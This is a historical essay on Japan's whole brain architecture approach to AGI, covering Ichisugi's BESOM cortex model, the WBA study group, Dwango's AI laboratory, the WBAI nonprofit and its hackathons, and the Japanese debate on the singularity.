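Suppose a sloppy letter appears between a T and an E. Its shape alone favours A over H by 60 to 40. But "THE" is a common word and "TAE" is not, so the context favours H by, say, 90 to 10. Multiplying gives 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for A and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for H, so the network assigns H a probability of 0.36 / 0.42, or about 86 percent. The deep networks of the time had more difficulty using context this way because they mostly passed information only upwards.

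The cortex resembles a Bayesian network in several ways. Its upward and downward connections differ, its cells exchange only local messages, and what people perceive depends on context. A connection between two cells also grows stronger when one makes the other fire, which is close to how a Bayesian network can learn its probabilities. Neuroscientists don't think the brain uses backpropagation, the standard training method of deep learning. Ichisugi therefore had some grounds for considering BESOM a more faithful model than deep learning, though these similarities don't prove that it was.

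The practical difficulty is size. If a node depends on 10 others and each of those can take 10 values, a full table of probabilities needs an entry for each of 10¹⁰ combinations. BESOM instead averages the separate influences of the *m* nodes on which a node X depends:

P(X | U₁, …, Uₘ) = (1/m) Σ P(X | Uᵢ)

This needs only 10 × 10 = 100 entries for each value of X, but the node can no longer represent cases where two causes have a special effect together.

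*全脳アーキテクチャと大脳皮質モデル BESOM の実用化研究の構想* ("A plan for research on WBA and the practical use of the cortex model BESOM"; Ichisugi, 2015) reports that the 2007 version of BESOM had a single hidden node and that its computing time doubled with every node added. By 2012, the time grew roughly in proportion to the number of nodes, and the networks had 10 to 100 hidden nodes. Ichisugi hoped to reach a million hidden nodes eventually.

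BESOM's results lagged well behind its theory. In an unpublished test, a four-layer version recognised about 92 percent of handwritten digits. On the same standard set of images, a simple linear classifier got 88 percent and the best deep networks got over 99.7 percent. These comparisons, which Ichisugi presented openly, suggest that in early 2014 BESOM was a worse engineering choice than less brain-like deep networks, at least for this task.

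### Why Ichisugi wanted built-in knowledge

Ichisugi argued that the brain could use ordinary principles and still perform much better because evolution has built a great deal of knowledge about the world into it. The argument relied on the "no free lunch" theorem of David Wolpert and William Macready.

Suppose a machine has seen that three lights are on and must guess whether a fourth is on. If every pattern of four lights is equally likely, the fourth is on in one of the two patterns that fit what it has seen, so no method of guessing beats a coin toss. A learner can do better only if it makes assumptions, called priors, that suit the problem.

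One of Ichisugi's examples, simplified here, shows what a prior does. A cup is 30 degrees to the right of the direction a person's body faces. When the eyes look straight ahead, the cup appears 30 degrees from the centre of view. When they turn 10 degrees to the right, it appears at 20 degrees, and when they turn 20 degrees, it appears at 10. A learner without priors has three unrelated pairs of numbers and no basis for predicting where the cup will appear when the eyes turn 25 degrees.

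Now suppose an engineer builds in the assumption that two independent causes, the object's position and the direction of the eyes, add up to produce what the learner sees. The learner then looks for a quantity that stays the same when the eyes move. With this prior, three examples are enough for it to find that the two numbers always sum to 30 and to predict correctly that the cup will appear at 5 degrees.

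The same prior causes errors when its assumption is false. The afterimage of a bright lamp stays in one place on the retina, so a learner that adds the two numbers will place it somewhere new in the room whenever the eyes turn. People see afterimages move in this way.

Ichisugi distinguished generic priors, which help with almost anything in the real world, from domain priors, which are specific to areas such as vision, language and movement. One generic prior is smoothness, the assumption that similar inputs usually have similar causes. Ichisugi took a list of ten generic priors from the deep learning researcher Yoshua Bengio and expected a fuller version of it to become the core of a future AGI. The brain's layout is useful mainly for the domain priors. For example, neuroscientists have found areas that represent an object's position relative to the eye, to the body and to the surroundings.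 An engineer can therefore see what sort of conversion between these frames of reference to build in, and where.

Ichisugi also said that this makes the brain less than fully general. It is specialised for the real world and could not cope with every environment.

In the 2016 article on hot topics in AI, Yamakawa described a trade-off that complicates the case for basing AGI on the brain. A learner's performance, Yamakawa wrote, depends on what its designer built in and what it got from data. The wider the range of tasks, the less a designer can build in that helps with all of them. Yamakawa also noted that as computers and datasets grew, machine learning had come to rely less on built-in knowledge and more on data. If that continued, the brain's priors would matter less every year.

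### Child AI, adult AI and Moravec's paradox

Matsuo gave business audiences a simpler explanation of what was new. "Adult AI" does things that normally take an expert, such as medical diagnosis, but people have to work out its features and model. "Child AI" uses deep learning to do what any small child can, such as recognising a cat or stacking blocks. Matsuo expected it to develop roughly as a child does, first in recognition, then in movement and finally in language.

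The contrast draws on a paradox that the roboticist Hans Moravec described in the 1980s. According to the blog post *Moravec's Paradox of Artificial Intelligence and a Possible Solution by Hiroshi Yamakawa* (2017), high-level reasoning takes relatively little computing power, while perception and movement take an enormous amount. Computers could therefore beat experts at chess when nobody could build a robot as clever as a dog. Matsuo thought deep learning was overturning the paradox, and that this was the essence of the AI boom.

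Yamakawa used the paradox to explain why AGI research could begin in earnest. Machines had had adult intelligence, which reasons with symbols, since the 1950s, but the child's kind, which learns from data, was not possible until there was enough computing power. Both were available from about 2015, so researchers could begin to join them. *Whole Brain Architecture Approach Is a Feasible Way* (Yamakawa, Osawa and Matsuo, 2016) describes the remaining problem as how to combine reusable knowledge to solve problems flexibly.

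Joining neural networks with classical reasoning is hard because the networks store what they learn as long lists of numbers, while classical reasoning works on symbols. Yamakawa's two options were to attach symbols to the numbers or to reason with the numbers directly. The brain offered little guidance on the second option, because Yamakawa had not yet seen any research relating it to the brain and most animals can hardly do this sort of reasoning.

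Yamakawa's other reasons for using the brain as a reference were more practical. Engineers usually divide a system into parts according to its purpose, but an AGI has too many purposes for that. A shared map of the brain also helps scattered developers notice missing functions and make parts that fit together later. These reasons hold even if the brain's layout is not the best design.

### The study group

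Interest in the argument was growing before the three organisers started their seminars. Ichisugi gave an invited talk at JSAI's 2013 convention on how the cortex resembles deep learning, telling AI researchers that the brain was "waiting to be understood" and that they should join in. JSAI (2013) reported that people stood at the back of the room.

The WBA study group first met in December 2013. The table combines Matsuo's attendance figures with those in Ichisugi's slides for a later meeting, *第37回 全脳アーキテクチャ勉強会* ("37th WBA study group"). The two sets of figures differ slightly.

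| Meeting | Date | Subject | Attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | December 2013 | Aims of the group | about 100 |
| 2nd | January 2014 | The cortex and deep learning | 230–250 |
| 3rd | April 2014 | The hippocampus and robot mapping | about 200 |
| 4th | June 2014 | Osaka meeting | about 100 |
| 5th | July 2014 | Decision-making | 200–230 |
| 6th | July 2014 | Integrated architectures | about 170 |
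| 7th | September 2014 | Emotion | 175–200 |
| 8th | November 2014 | Learning from sequences | about 200 |
| 9th | February 2015 | Representation learning | about 200 |

The tenth meeting, in May 2015, drew 450 people. The audience included researchers and many people from companies. Several meetings took place at the head office of Recruit, a staffing and internet company.

The programme followed the argument closely, taking brain regions and abilities in turn, with speakers from both brain science and engineering. The third meeting, for example, covered the hippocampus and SLAM, a technique robots use to map a place while working out their own position in it. The hippocampus seems to do something similar for animals.

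Ichisugi learned a lot from the meetings, including how SLAM differs from the hippocampus and how planning relates to reinforcement learning. After a year and a half, Ichisugi had the impression that no major obstacle prevented imitating the architecture of the whole brain. But this impression came from talks, and nobody had yet connected the parts and made them work.

### What the hypothesis left open

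Takahashi and colleagues called the central hypothesis something to test by building systems over about a decade, and listed three points that could turn out to be false.

The brain might not divide neatly into modules. The cortex has about 200 million tiny columns of cells, each connected to some 60,000 others. If the connections were random, there would be 60,000² = 3.6 billion two-step paths from each column, many times the number of columns, so nearly every column would be within two steps of every other. Anatomy does reveal distinct organs and areas, but these don't necessarily perform separate computations.

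Even if the modules are real, a short algorithm might not capture what each one does. An engineer might then have to model every cell and connection, which would bring back the problem of simulating the brain.

Finally, Takahashi and colleagues admitted that a single learner's behavior looks different in kind from a human brain's, and that combining learners might never produce the equivalent of a brain. They could point to systems that captioned photographs by feeding an image network's output into a language network, but those joined only two learners. DeepMind's game player did not count as an example because it was not modular. They wanted several examples in which two or, preferably, three or more learners, arranged as in the brain, did something none could do alone. They intended their software platform, BriCA, to make such experiments easier.

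They also described a practical problem with joining modules that learn. When one module learns, its output changes, and other modules that adapted to the old output may stop working. The brain seems to manage this partly by settling its lower visual areas first, so engineers might also have to train their modules in a carefully chosen order. A single network trained all at once largely avoids the problem because every part adjusts to the same goal.

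### How the argument has held up

Supporters of the first premise became less confident in it. In 2014 Ichisugi thought that rough models of all the main brain organs were available. By 2021 Yamakawa, in *The whole brain architecture approach*, considered a reference to whole organs such as the hippocampus "too weak" to recreate what the brain does, and wrote that neuroscientists had described the operating principles of only a few regions. He proposed that programmers work from a much finer map of circuits and their likely functions.

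Others also looked for a better way to connect the modules. Mizutani, Ueno and colleagues, in *Whole brain architecture development based on connectomes* (2017), proposed basing the wiring on data from actual neural circuits. Taniguchi and colleagues (2022) proposed joining the modules through one large probabilistic model. Neither proposal has produced a general intelligence.

At the study group's 37th meeting in 2023, Ichisugi said that AI billed as brain-inspired had been unsuccessful, while techniques unlike the brain had succeeded, such as large language models and the transformer, the network design behind them. (The slides are dated February 2022, but they mention ChatGPT, which came out that November.) BESOM was still unfinished, and research on Bayesian models of the cortex had stalled because large simulations were too difficult.

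Language models built on transformers now have most of what the Japanese group meant by generality, without copying the brain's layout. They write software, prove theorems, answer questions on almost any subject and do many tasks that their designers never planned for. A transformer repeats much the same block many times and has no separate parts modelled on the hippocampus or the basal ganglia. The models learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text, with reinforcement learning added later.

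Matsuo was largely right that learned representations were what AI had been missing. But development did not follow the expected order. By 2022 machines could hold a fluent conversation, while no robot could be trusted to tidy a room. In *Realizing Linguistic Functions via the Whole Brain Architecture Approach*, Arakawa (2016) had argued that imitating the brain would be an advantageous way to reach human-level language, but language was where systems that did not imitate the brain did best.

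The no-free-lunch argument still holds, though it supports a different strategy. Transformers also have priors, but fairly weak ones, and they learn from an enormous quantity of human writing, which provides much of what Ichisugi hoped to build in by hand. Yamakawa had pointed out this shift from design to data in 2016. A child learns to speak from far less language than these models need, so studying the brain may still help engineers build systems that learn from little data.

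The central hypothesis is only that people *can* build AGI by imitating the brain, so none of this refutes it, but the approach no longer looks like the quickest route. Ichisugi still believed in 2023 that people who deeply understood both the brain and machine learning could build a human-like AGI, and suggested that earlier attempts had failed because so few people had that understanding. That may be true, but it would be hard to show without a working system. Ichisugi's next goal was a modest demonstration in a world as simple as an old dungeon-exploring computer game.

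## Dwango's laboratory, the nonprofit and the hackathons

The WBA group needed people to write its brain-like modules, software to connect them into a machine, and money for both. From late 2014, much of the money came from Dwango, a Tokyo internet company best known for its video-sharing site, Niconico. WBAI, a nonprofit founded in August 2015, tried to find people to write the modules.

### Why a video company paid for AGI research

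Nobuo Kawakami founded Dwango in 1997 and helped run Niconico from 2006. In April 2014 Kawakami, the company's chairman, attended the third meeting of the WBA study group. He became interested in whole brain architecture, and in November 2014 Dwango opened an AI laboratory with Yamakawa as director. In an August 2015 interview with Dentsu-ho, Yamakawa traced the laboratory to Kawakami's visit to the study group.

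Dwango already had a public connection with AI through a series of matches it organised between computer programs and professional players of shogi, or Japanese chess. Yamakawa had also joined a shogi project with the RIKEN research institute around 2007 that used brain experiments to study players' intuition.

It is less clear what Kawakami expected Dwango to gain from the laboratory. A career summary from Kyoto University lists AI and education among the new ventures he was working on at the time. Yamakawa described the laboratory's purpose in almost charitable terms, as helping to provide the next generation with AI that would be useful for problems such as climate change and food shortages.

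Yamakawa also gave a commercial argument about Japan as a whole. Google earned its money from online advertising, and better AI made the advertising more accurate, so Google could put its profits back into AI and expect more profit. Japan had no large internet companies with a business like this, so Japanese companies had less reason to invest in AI.

Meanwhile, general methods were reducing the advantages of specialised ones. A company could once lead in face recognition by refining a system for faces. Then deep learning allowed one method to recognise many kinds of objects, which made years of work on faces less valuable. Yamakawa expected the same in robotics, where Japanese engineers excelled at writing control programs by hand. Once robots learned from data, Yamakawa said, competitors would overtake the hand-written programs so quickly that Japan could not catch up.

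This is a decent argument for someone in Japan to pay for research on general AI, but not for a video company to do it, since Dwango had no obvious way to make money from it either. The laboratory seems to have depended on Kawakami's personal interest and Dwango's spare money.

### A hub with a small research programme

In its first year, the laboratory was mainly a place for AGI researchers to make contact with each other. Ichisugi and Matsuo became visiting researchers, according to Dentsu-ho, so all three founders of the study group were now connected with it. The laboratory also provided an office for WBAI.

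The Future of Life Institute's *Full Transcript* (2017) introduces Yamakawa as the laboratory's director, WBAI's chairperson and chief editor at JSAI, with further posts at several universities. These roles let Yamakawa connect a company, a nonprofit and a learned society, but they also meant that much of Japanese AGI research depended on one person's time.

The laboratory published work at the International Conference on Neural Information Processing, which met in Kyoto in October 2016 and held two sessions on the whole brain architecture. The programme from APNNS, the Asia-Pacific society for neural network research, lists ten papers in those sessions, five of which had at least one author from Dwango. Yamakawa co-chaired both sessions, so they are better evidence of the laboratory's ability to organise than of outside interest in its ideas.

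The laboratory made its most direct attempt at an architecture in 2017. Mizutani and colleagues started with rodents, because neuroscientists know far more about the wiring of a mouse's brain than a human's, and the overall layout is similar. They took their data from a public atlas by the Allen Institute for Brain Science in the United States. Researchers had made the atlas by injecting a tracer into one brain region after another, in 2,279 experiments, and recording where it ended up.

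Mizutani and colleagues picked the 104 of the atlas's 295 regions that belong to the cortex, thalamus, basal ganglia and hippocampus. They estimated the strength of each connection from the amount of tracer in the receiving region. For areas of the cortex, they also worked out which connections run forward, from the senses towards higher areas, and which run back. A programmer needs to know these directions to arrange the layers of a deep network.

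The table was supposed to limit which modules developers could connect. Someone writing a touch module would look up the region for touch, see which other regions receive its signals and connect the module only to those. This would let people who had never met write modules that fitted together.

But a wiring table does not specify the algorithm each region runs. Mizutani and colleagues answered that, in the cortex at least, an area's function depends mainly on which areas send it input and which receive its output. If they are right, a general learning algorithm given the same connections as a cortical area would develop that area's function. They had not yet built enough of the system to test this.

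Dwango closed the laboratory in March 2019 for financial reasons, after its business had slumped, and not because of a scientific verdict on the whole brain architecture (WBA). Still, the laboratory had lasted less than four and a half years, while supporters of WBA had expected to need about ten to test their hypothesis. WBAI lost its office and moved into space provided by Garm, a robotics and AGI startup. Yamakawa joined Matsuo's laboratory at the University of Tokyo that year (Shimizu, 2019, *Activity Report for 2019*).

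### The nonprofit

The study group needed a more permanent organisation because seminars alone could not produce software. *The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative* (Arakawa and Yamakawa, 2016) gives the purpose of the nonprofit, WBAI, as supporting research towards AI with human-like abilities by studying the whole brain's architecture. WBAI planned to train a community of researchers from AI, neuroscience, cognitive science and machine learning, and to do some of the basic development itself. Yamakawa chaired the organisation, and Koichi Takahashi of RIKEN, lead author of the 2015 paper on the central hypothesis, was a vice-chair.

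WBAI asked companies and others to become supporting members. Companies also gave help in kind, such as the Tokyo hall that Panasonic provided for the study group's fourteenth meeting in May 2016. Kenji Doya, an adviser to WBAI, got a project on brain-like AI accepted into the government's programme for Japan's next flagship supercomputer. This brought state support to related research under Doya's leadership, but it did not make WBAI a well-funded laboratory.

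Some people found it hard to tell WBAI and Dwango apart. The business newspaper *Nikkei* described WBAI as a joint body of industry and universities, led by Dwango and the University of Tokyo, that would make its AI available to participants. WBAI published a correction the same day, and the Japanese bookmarking site Hatena reproduces part of it. WBAI acknowledged that its leaders had their main jobs at Dwango, the University of Tokyo and national institutes such as RIKEN, but wrote that an independent board and steering committee set its policy and that it kept separate accounts. It also wrote that its basic policy was to make its AI technology completely public.

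WBAI was formally independent of Dwango's laboratory but shared a chair, an office and much of its technical staff with it. All four people who wrote the 2017 paper on mouse brain wiring belonged to both organisations. The separation was still useful, because WBAI survived when Dwango closed the laboratory.

### The case for developing AGI in the open

Yamakawa explained the policy of openness at the *WIRED* singularity event in September 2015. He argued that AI would have a huge effect on society and that AI experts could not think of everything that mattered. People with many kinds of expertise should therefore develop AGI together, he said, much as users produce the content of some websites. Niconico, the sponsor's video site, is one example, since users make most of its videos. At the same event, Goertzel compared the open-source AGI project OpenCog to Linux, the free operating system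 that volunteers and companies maintain together.

Openness also suited the technical plan. A shared brain-like architecture lets people work on separate modules, but only if they can see the design and access the other parts. This was probably the most pressing reason for openness, because the nonprofit was small and could not hire many engineers.

Another reason was political, since a single company that built AGI in secret might keep most of the benefits and all of the control. Masayoshi Nakamura and Yamakawa subtitled their 2016 paper on a simulated test world "Toward Democratic AGI". The stated reason for JSAI's support of WBAI's second hackathon was that disclosing the technology itself would help people work out how humans and fast-improving AI could live together. Yamakawa told Dentsu-ho that WBAI would promote AGI in the public interest.

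One objection to openness is that it also spreads dangerous abilities. Anyone who can download a hospital's AI system can also adapt it for something else, and nobody can recall a program once thousands of people have copies. In the Dentsu-ho interview, Yamakawa pointed out that people could do great harm with AI even if it never went out of control, as they could with nuclear technology and biotechnology. The nuclear comparison supports the objection, since nobody suggests publishing complete instructions for a nuclear weapon so that more kinds of experts can comment.

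Almost all the AGI projects in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) were in the United States or a country allied with it, which could make them easier to regulate. But most of them published their code, so people anywhere could contribute. A government that regulates the original developers has little power over someone abroad who continues from a copy.

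Yamakawa answered in the interview that society should work out how to control AI before it surpasses people, and that this would make the extreme risks small enough. He said the work would need many disciplines, but specialists in ethics or economics cannot discuss a technology they know nothing about, so the people building AGI should disclose technical information.

This is a good reason to explain a system's design, test results and weaknesses, but a much weaker reason to release everything needed to run it. An ethicist can judge whether a machine should make medical decisions without having a copy of it. The two public statements from WBAI's side also differ on how much to release. Yamakawa spoke of disclosing information "appropriately", which may mean less than everything, while the correction to *Nikkei* promised complete publication as the basic policy.

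Openness also probably would not have weakened the large companies much. Open code helps outsiders take part, but Google could download WBAI's code too, and had far more computers to run it on.

WBAI's releases were not dangerous at the time, and its release policy would have become risky only if the project had succeeded. The software passed numbers between small programs, and the simulated animals were still learning which way to turn in a maze.

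### BriCA and the simulated world

BriCA (Brain-inspired Computing Architecture) is a software platform that WBAI's developers created to connect machine-learning modules written by different people. It can run any number of modules together. The modules exchange lists of numbers, which represent the signals travelling along a bundle of nerve fibres. A separate description language records how the modules are connected, so developers can share a wiring plan without sharing a programming language or operating system.

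Google's TensorFlow, which became a far more popular tool for machine learning, also represents computation as a network. In a post for WBAI, Takahashi praised its design but noted that its network connects mathematical operations on blocks of numbers, while BriCA's connects modules of a mind or robot. This makes BriCA more like ROS, the software that many roboticists use to connect a robot's sensors, planning and motors. A developer could write one module in TensorFlow and still need something like BriCA to connect it to the rest.

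To give the modules a world to act in, Dwango's laboratory built LIS ("Life in Silico") on Unity, a commercial video game engine. LIS sends what a simulated animal senses to the program that controls it, then sends the program's chosen action back to the game. A simulated animal can repeat the same task thousands of times without the slowness and breakdowns of a real robot. A game engine also supplies ready-made physics and graphics.

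Mizutani and colleagues used BriCA and LIS together in an experiment modelled on research into touch in mice. An agent moves along a Y-shaped corridor with a reward at the end of one arm, behind a wall that hides it from the fork. Just before the fork, the agent crosses one of two kinds of floor, and the kind determines which arm has the reward. Each floor appears half the time, so an agent that ignores it will choose correctly about half the time.

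Three modules control the agent:

- A vision module receives a picture of 227 × 227 pixels from a camera on the agent's head.
- A touch module receives a much coarser picture, 10 × 10 pixels, from a camera at the agent's feet. Lighter patches stand for raised parts of the floor.
- An action module, in the place of the basal ganglia, receives the output of the other two and chooses whether to turn left, turn right or go forward.

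The vision and touch modules are convolutional networks, the kind of deep network that had done well at recognising images. The action module uses Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates how much reward each action will bring.

The following example uses invented numbers and runs all modules in step, which is the simplest way to run such a system. Each module reads its input, calculates, and then publishes its output for the others to read at the next step. The agent has just arrived on a rough floor near the fork.

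| Module | What it reads | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | Camera picture of the fork | (0.8, 0.2): probably a fork, probably not open corridor |
| Touch | Camera picture of the floor | (0.9, 0.1): probably rough, probably not smooth |
| Action | The vision and touch output from the step before, when the agent was in the plain corridor | "Go forward" |

The action module runs one step behind the others because it can read only what they have already published. At the next step it receives (0.8, 0.2, 0.9, 0.1) and estimates a value of 0.6 for turning left, 0.2 for turning right and 0.1 for going forward. It publishes "turn left", and LIS turns the agent. In a real network the lists are much longer and individual numbers rarely have such a clear meaning.

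When the attempt ends, the action module adjusts its estimate. In simplified form:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward − old value)

With a learning rate of 0.1 and a reward of 1, the value of turning left on the rough floor rises from 0.6 to 0.6 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.64. Without a reward, it falls to 0.54. After many attempts, the agent should turn one way on the rough floor and the other way on the smooth one.

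BriCA can also run its modules asynchronously, so a quick touch module does not have to wait for a slow vision module. This is closer to how a brain works, but it makes mistakes harder to trace, because the action module may combine a new signal from the feet with an old one from the eyes.

Unlike an animal, the agent cannot remember which floor it crossed, because none of the three modules stores the feel of the floor after the agent leaves it. The agent therefore has to start turning while it is still on the patch or lose the clue. Mizutani and colleagues described the modules and the maze but gave no figures for how well the agent learned, so the experiment is better evidence that the software could be connected than that a brain-like arrangement had any advantage.

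### The first hackathon, 2015

In September 2015, a month after its founding, WBAI held its first hackathon, a short event where teams build software on a common theme. It was an inexpensive way to find out who could write brain-like modules and to bring in students who had no laboratory working on AGI.

Takeshi Itoh, Ayaka Kato and Jumpei Ukita won. Hokkaido University's *Student Awards* (2015) lists Itoh as a fifth-year medical student who received the WBAI award on 23 September for "Curiosity-based exploration using place cell". Place cells are nerve cells in the hippocampus that each fire when an animal is in a particular spot, and the animal uses them together to work out where it is.

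An agent that seeks only reward has little reason to explore an empty building. Curiosity gives it a reason by rewarding it for finding something new. In a common scheme, the agent receives a bonus of 1/√*n* on its *n*th visit to a place. The bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth, so the agent soon does better by going somewhere else. Place cells make this counting possible by letting the agent recognise a place when it returns, even from a different direction.

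The winners also worked on how place cells form. An animal in an unfamiliar room must learn from what it senses which cell should represent which spot. They presented this part of the work on 7 November 2015 at a conference on biologically inspired cognitive architectures in Lyon. BICA 2015's *The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative* (2015) lists their ten-minute talk as "Modeling the Development of Place Cells in Hippocampus". The talk was part of a one-hour session on WBA, which ended with a panel on whether WBA is the same as simulating the whole brain.

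The entry suited WBAI's purpose well because it was a small example of brain-like modules doing together what neither does well alone. A map in the hippocampus is of little use without something that decides where to go, and a learner that seeks rewards does better with a map. The talk also gave three students an audience abroad within seven weeks. But WBAI was a sponsor of the conference and organised the session, so the invitation was more a part of the prize than a judgement by outside experts.

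### Three hackathons in 2016

Two more hackathons came before the second annual one. In April 2016 Dwango's laboratory held one to try out LIS, and about 150 people took part. In *AGI in Japan, 2016*, Arakawa, who worked for WBAI, called it a great success. WBAI had been short of researchers in Japan, but it now had evidence that many engineers would work on AGI as a hobby if they had a simulated world to try things in.

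WBAI had planned for the long term, but DeepMind was advancing so quickly that WBAI's people feared it would reach AGI first, and by a route somewhat like their own. Arakawa had written a memo with a scenario in which DeepMind did so by 2018. That did not happen, but the worry helped lead WBAI to focus less on directing research and more on popularizing new AGI techniques.

A hackathon in July followed the new plan. Participants worked with deep predictive coding networks, a design from the American neuroscientist David Cox's group. Such a network learns by predicting its next input. If it predicts a brightness of 80 for a point in the next video frame and the actual value is 83, the lower layer passes only the error, 3, to the higher layer, which uses it to improve the next prediction. Information therefore flows down as well as up, a feature of the brain that Ichisugi had found missing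 from ordinary deep networks. After the event, WBAI set up a developers' community, SIG-WBA, to keep the hobbyists involved.

WBAI's second annual hackathon ran from 8 to 10 October 2016 at Keio University's Hiyoshi campus, in connection with JSAI's 30th anniversary. The theme was autonomy, meaning an unbroken cycle in which an agent recognises its situation, decides what to do and acts. WBAI gave participants a simple prototype of a brain-like architecture, already connected to a game-engine virtual world where it could act and learn, and asked them to make "something" with it.

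Without the prototype, a team might have spent most of the three days getting a camera picture into a network. With a working agent to start from, the team could replace one module and see at once whether the agent behaved differently. The open-ended task was probably less helpful to the research. If one team makes its agent better at avoiding walls and another gives its own emotions, judges can pick the one they like best, but it is hard to say which brought AGI closer.

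Arakawa acknowledged two problems WBAI faced at the end of 2016. Google, OpenAI and the Czech company GoodAI had released their own simulated worlds, which was good for everyone, including WBAI, but someone had to find time to examine them. The more serious problem was that WBAI had not yet produced the basic brain-like architecture that was supposed to attract engineers and researchers. Participants could write interesting modules, but they had no agreed larger design to put them in.

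### "Wake up, Hippocampus!", 2017

WBAI called its 2017 hackathon "Wake up, Hippocampus!", returning to the brain region featured in the first hackathon's winning entry. The choice was sensible because the hippocampus had been Yamakawa's subject at the Oxford conference in 2012 and was the part of the brain most obviously missing from DeepMind's game player. A single brain region also gives teams a clearer target than an open-ended theme, and judges can compare entries more easily when they all try to do the same job.

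Mizutani and colleagues at the laboratory planned to test their simulated mouse that year on the Morris water maze, a standard experiment on spatial memory. An animal swims in cloudy water until it finds a platform hidden just below the surface. On later attempts it starts from a different side, so it has to remember where the platform is and cannot just repeat the same movements. Rats with a damaged hippocampus do badly at this. The team also planned to use a maze with two to eight arms, which tests whether the animal remembers where it has already been.

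Both tests would have been hard for the three-module agent above, because it reacts only to its current input and has no memory of earlier input. Adding a hippocampus module and measuring the improvement would have been a fair small test of the central hypothesis. If the agent had performed no better with that module than with an ordinary memory of the same size, the module's resemblance to the brain would have added nothing.

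### Papers, code and people

The hackathons were better at attracting people than at producing science. The clearest research result is the 2015 winners' conference talk. The papers from Kyoto came mostly from people who already worked on WBA and would probably have written them without the hackathons. Three days is enough to build a demonstration but seldom enough to compare it with other methods, and without such comparisons the central hypothesis remained untested.

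BriCA and LIS lasted longer, since their developers put both on the code-sharing site GitHub, as WBAI's policy of openness required. But a shared platform is valuable mainly when many people use it. Far larger teams maintained TensorFlow and the big laboratories' simulated worlds, and an engineer with a free weekend had good reasons to learn those instead. WBAI adapted by giving a prize in the 2019 Animal-AI Olympics, a contest that tests AI agents on problems from research on animal intelligence. This let it encourage brain-like designs without maintaining the test itself.

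The laboratory also helped younger researchers such as Masahiko Osawa, who worked there while at Keio University, wrote with Yamakawa and Matsuo on the case for WBA, and presented a model of short-term memory in Kyoto. But most of the people who have kept WBAI going were organisers from the start. At JSAI's convention in May 2025, Yamakawa and Arakawa were still presenting work for WBAI with two colleagues, in a session that included several talks from the group (Yamakawa, Tawatsuji and colleagues (2025)).

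WBAI has since concentrated on a reference design of the brain for programmers, which Arakawa identified in 2016 as the missing piece. It now asks neuroscientists and engineers to submit parts of the design as data. Its first international workshop, held online in July 2024, drew more than 100 people, according to the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative's *[Call for Data & Papers] 2nd International Whole Brain Architecture Workshop* (2024). WBAI has had more trouble raising money. From October 2022 to October 2025 it ran a monthly crowdfunding campaign on academist, a Japanese site for research projects. *2025年8月版WBAI研究開発進捗報告* ("WBAI research and development progress report, August 2025"), by Yamakawa, 布川 and 田和辻 (2025), is one of its regular updates to the campaign's seven supporters.

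## The debate on the singularity

The WBA study group spent most of its meetings on how to build AGI. A larger and more varied set of people, including an astrophysicist, a supercomputer maker, a novelist and a consultant at an office equipment company, argued about what would happen if somebody built it. Some feared the machines themselves, some feared the people who would own them, and others feared that Japan would not own any.

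### From a Fujitsu symposium to a packed hall

In May 2013, JSAI's journal brought Fujitsu's September 2012 symposium to AI researchers by printing it as a special feature called "Singularity Age: Coevolution with Superhuman Intelligence". The contents list (Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, 2013) has nine items, from the editors' introduction by Yamakawa and colleagues to Yamakawa's report on the Oxford conferences. The shogi master Kunio Yonenaga wrote about losing to a computer. Neil Jacobstein of Singularity University, a Californian training organisation that Kurzweil helped to found, wrote about the challenges of the singularity.

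The longest item was a panel discussion in three parts. The first, *Origin of Singularity* (Dutton, Maeno and colleagues, 2013), was about why people had tried to create AI at all. The second was about how a brain differs from a computer. The third, *The Future of Singularity* (Dutton, Jacobstein and colleagues, 2013), was about how people and computers might evolve together. The speakers came from internet studies, design, management and game research, and few of them built AI systems. The computer scientist Alan Kay and the philosopher Catherine Malabou contributed video messages.

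None of the nine titles mentions safety or control. Titles are weak evidence of what people said, but "coevolution" is an optimistic word, since it assumes that people will survive and adapt. The same issue began a series of survey papers on deep learning, which soon made forecasts of AGI seem less far-fetched.

The Hollywood film *Transcendence*, in which Johnny Depp plays an AI researcher whose mind is copied into a computer, prompted further debate. JSAI's convention held a panel on it in May 2014, and it helped to inspire a special feature in the January 2015 issue of the Information Processing Society's magazine, *The Future of Humanity and ICT: 30 Years to the Singularity?* Its editor, Masahiko Tsukamoto (2015), a specialist in wearable computers at Kobe University, thought the film had sacrificed the serious question to entertainment. In *編集にあたって* ("From the editor"), Tsukamoto wrote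 that Western governments and companies were investing heavily in the subject, while Japan spent almost nothing on it and left it out of its science strategy.

Interest grew quickly that year. *シンギュラリティの最新動向* ("The latest on the singularity"), a set of slides from June by Masayuki Hiroguchi (2015), listed a series on the national broadcaster NHK, a government study group and a warning from the physicist Stephen Hawking that computers would overtake people within 100 years. Hiroguchi, a consultant at Ricoh Japan, belonged to a working group on the singularity that computer security specialists had set up in March 2014.

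*WIRED* Japan's summit in September 2015 was the high point. The economy ministry co-hosted it, and the organisers had to add a second room to fit everyone, according to Dentsu-ho. Apart from Ichisugi, who spoke on the risks of human-like AI, the Japanese speakers talked mostly about how to build the technology and how Japan could benefit from it.

### Matsuda and the 2045 problem

Takuya Matsuda, a retired professor of astrophysics at Kobe University, did the most to popularize the idea of the singularity in Japan. Two months before the Fujitsu symposium, he introduced Kurzweil's forecast to readers of a science museum's magazine in *技術的特異点* ("The technological singularity"; Matsuda, 2012), describing it as an ultra-optimistic view. Matsuda wrote that Kurzweil expected computer-enhanced intelligence to be more than a trillion times that of all humanity by mid-century. The Kurzweil passage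 that Tsukamoto later quoted says only a billion times.

Matsuda's book on the 2045 problem followed within months. Its title echoes the "2000 problem", the Japanese name for the fear that computers would fail when the year changed from 99 to 00. Hiroguchi compared the two directly in *シンギュラリティとは* ("What is the singularity?"), saying that the year 2000 had passed almost without incident but that 2045 would be on another scale. The two dates are very different, because programmers knew exactly which fault would strike in 2000 and when, while the 2045 date came from extrapolating a curve.

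In *2045 年問題* ("The 2045 problem"), written for JSAI's convention, Matsuda (2014) set out his full argument about the singularity. He expected the fuels and minerals that industrial civilisation depends on to run short within decades, and he dismissed a sustainable steady state as a dream. He concluded that by 2100 humanity would either fall back into a stone age or become something superhuman, which made the singularity more a way out than a threat.

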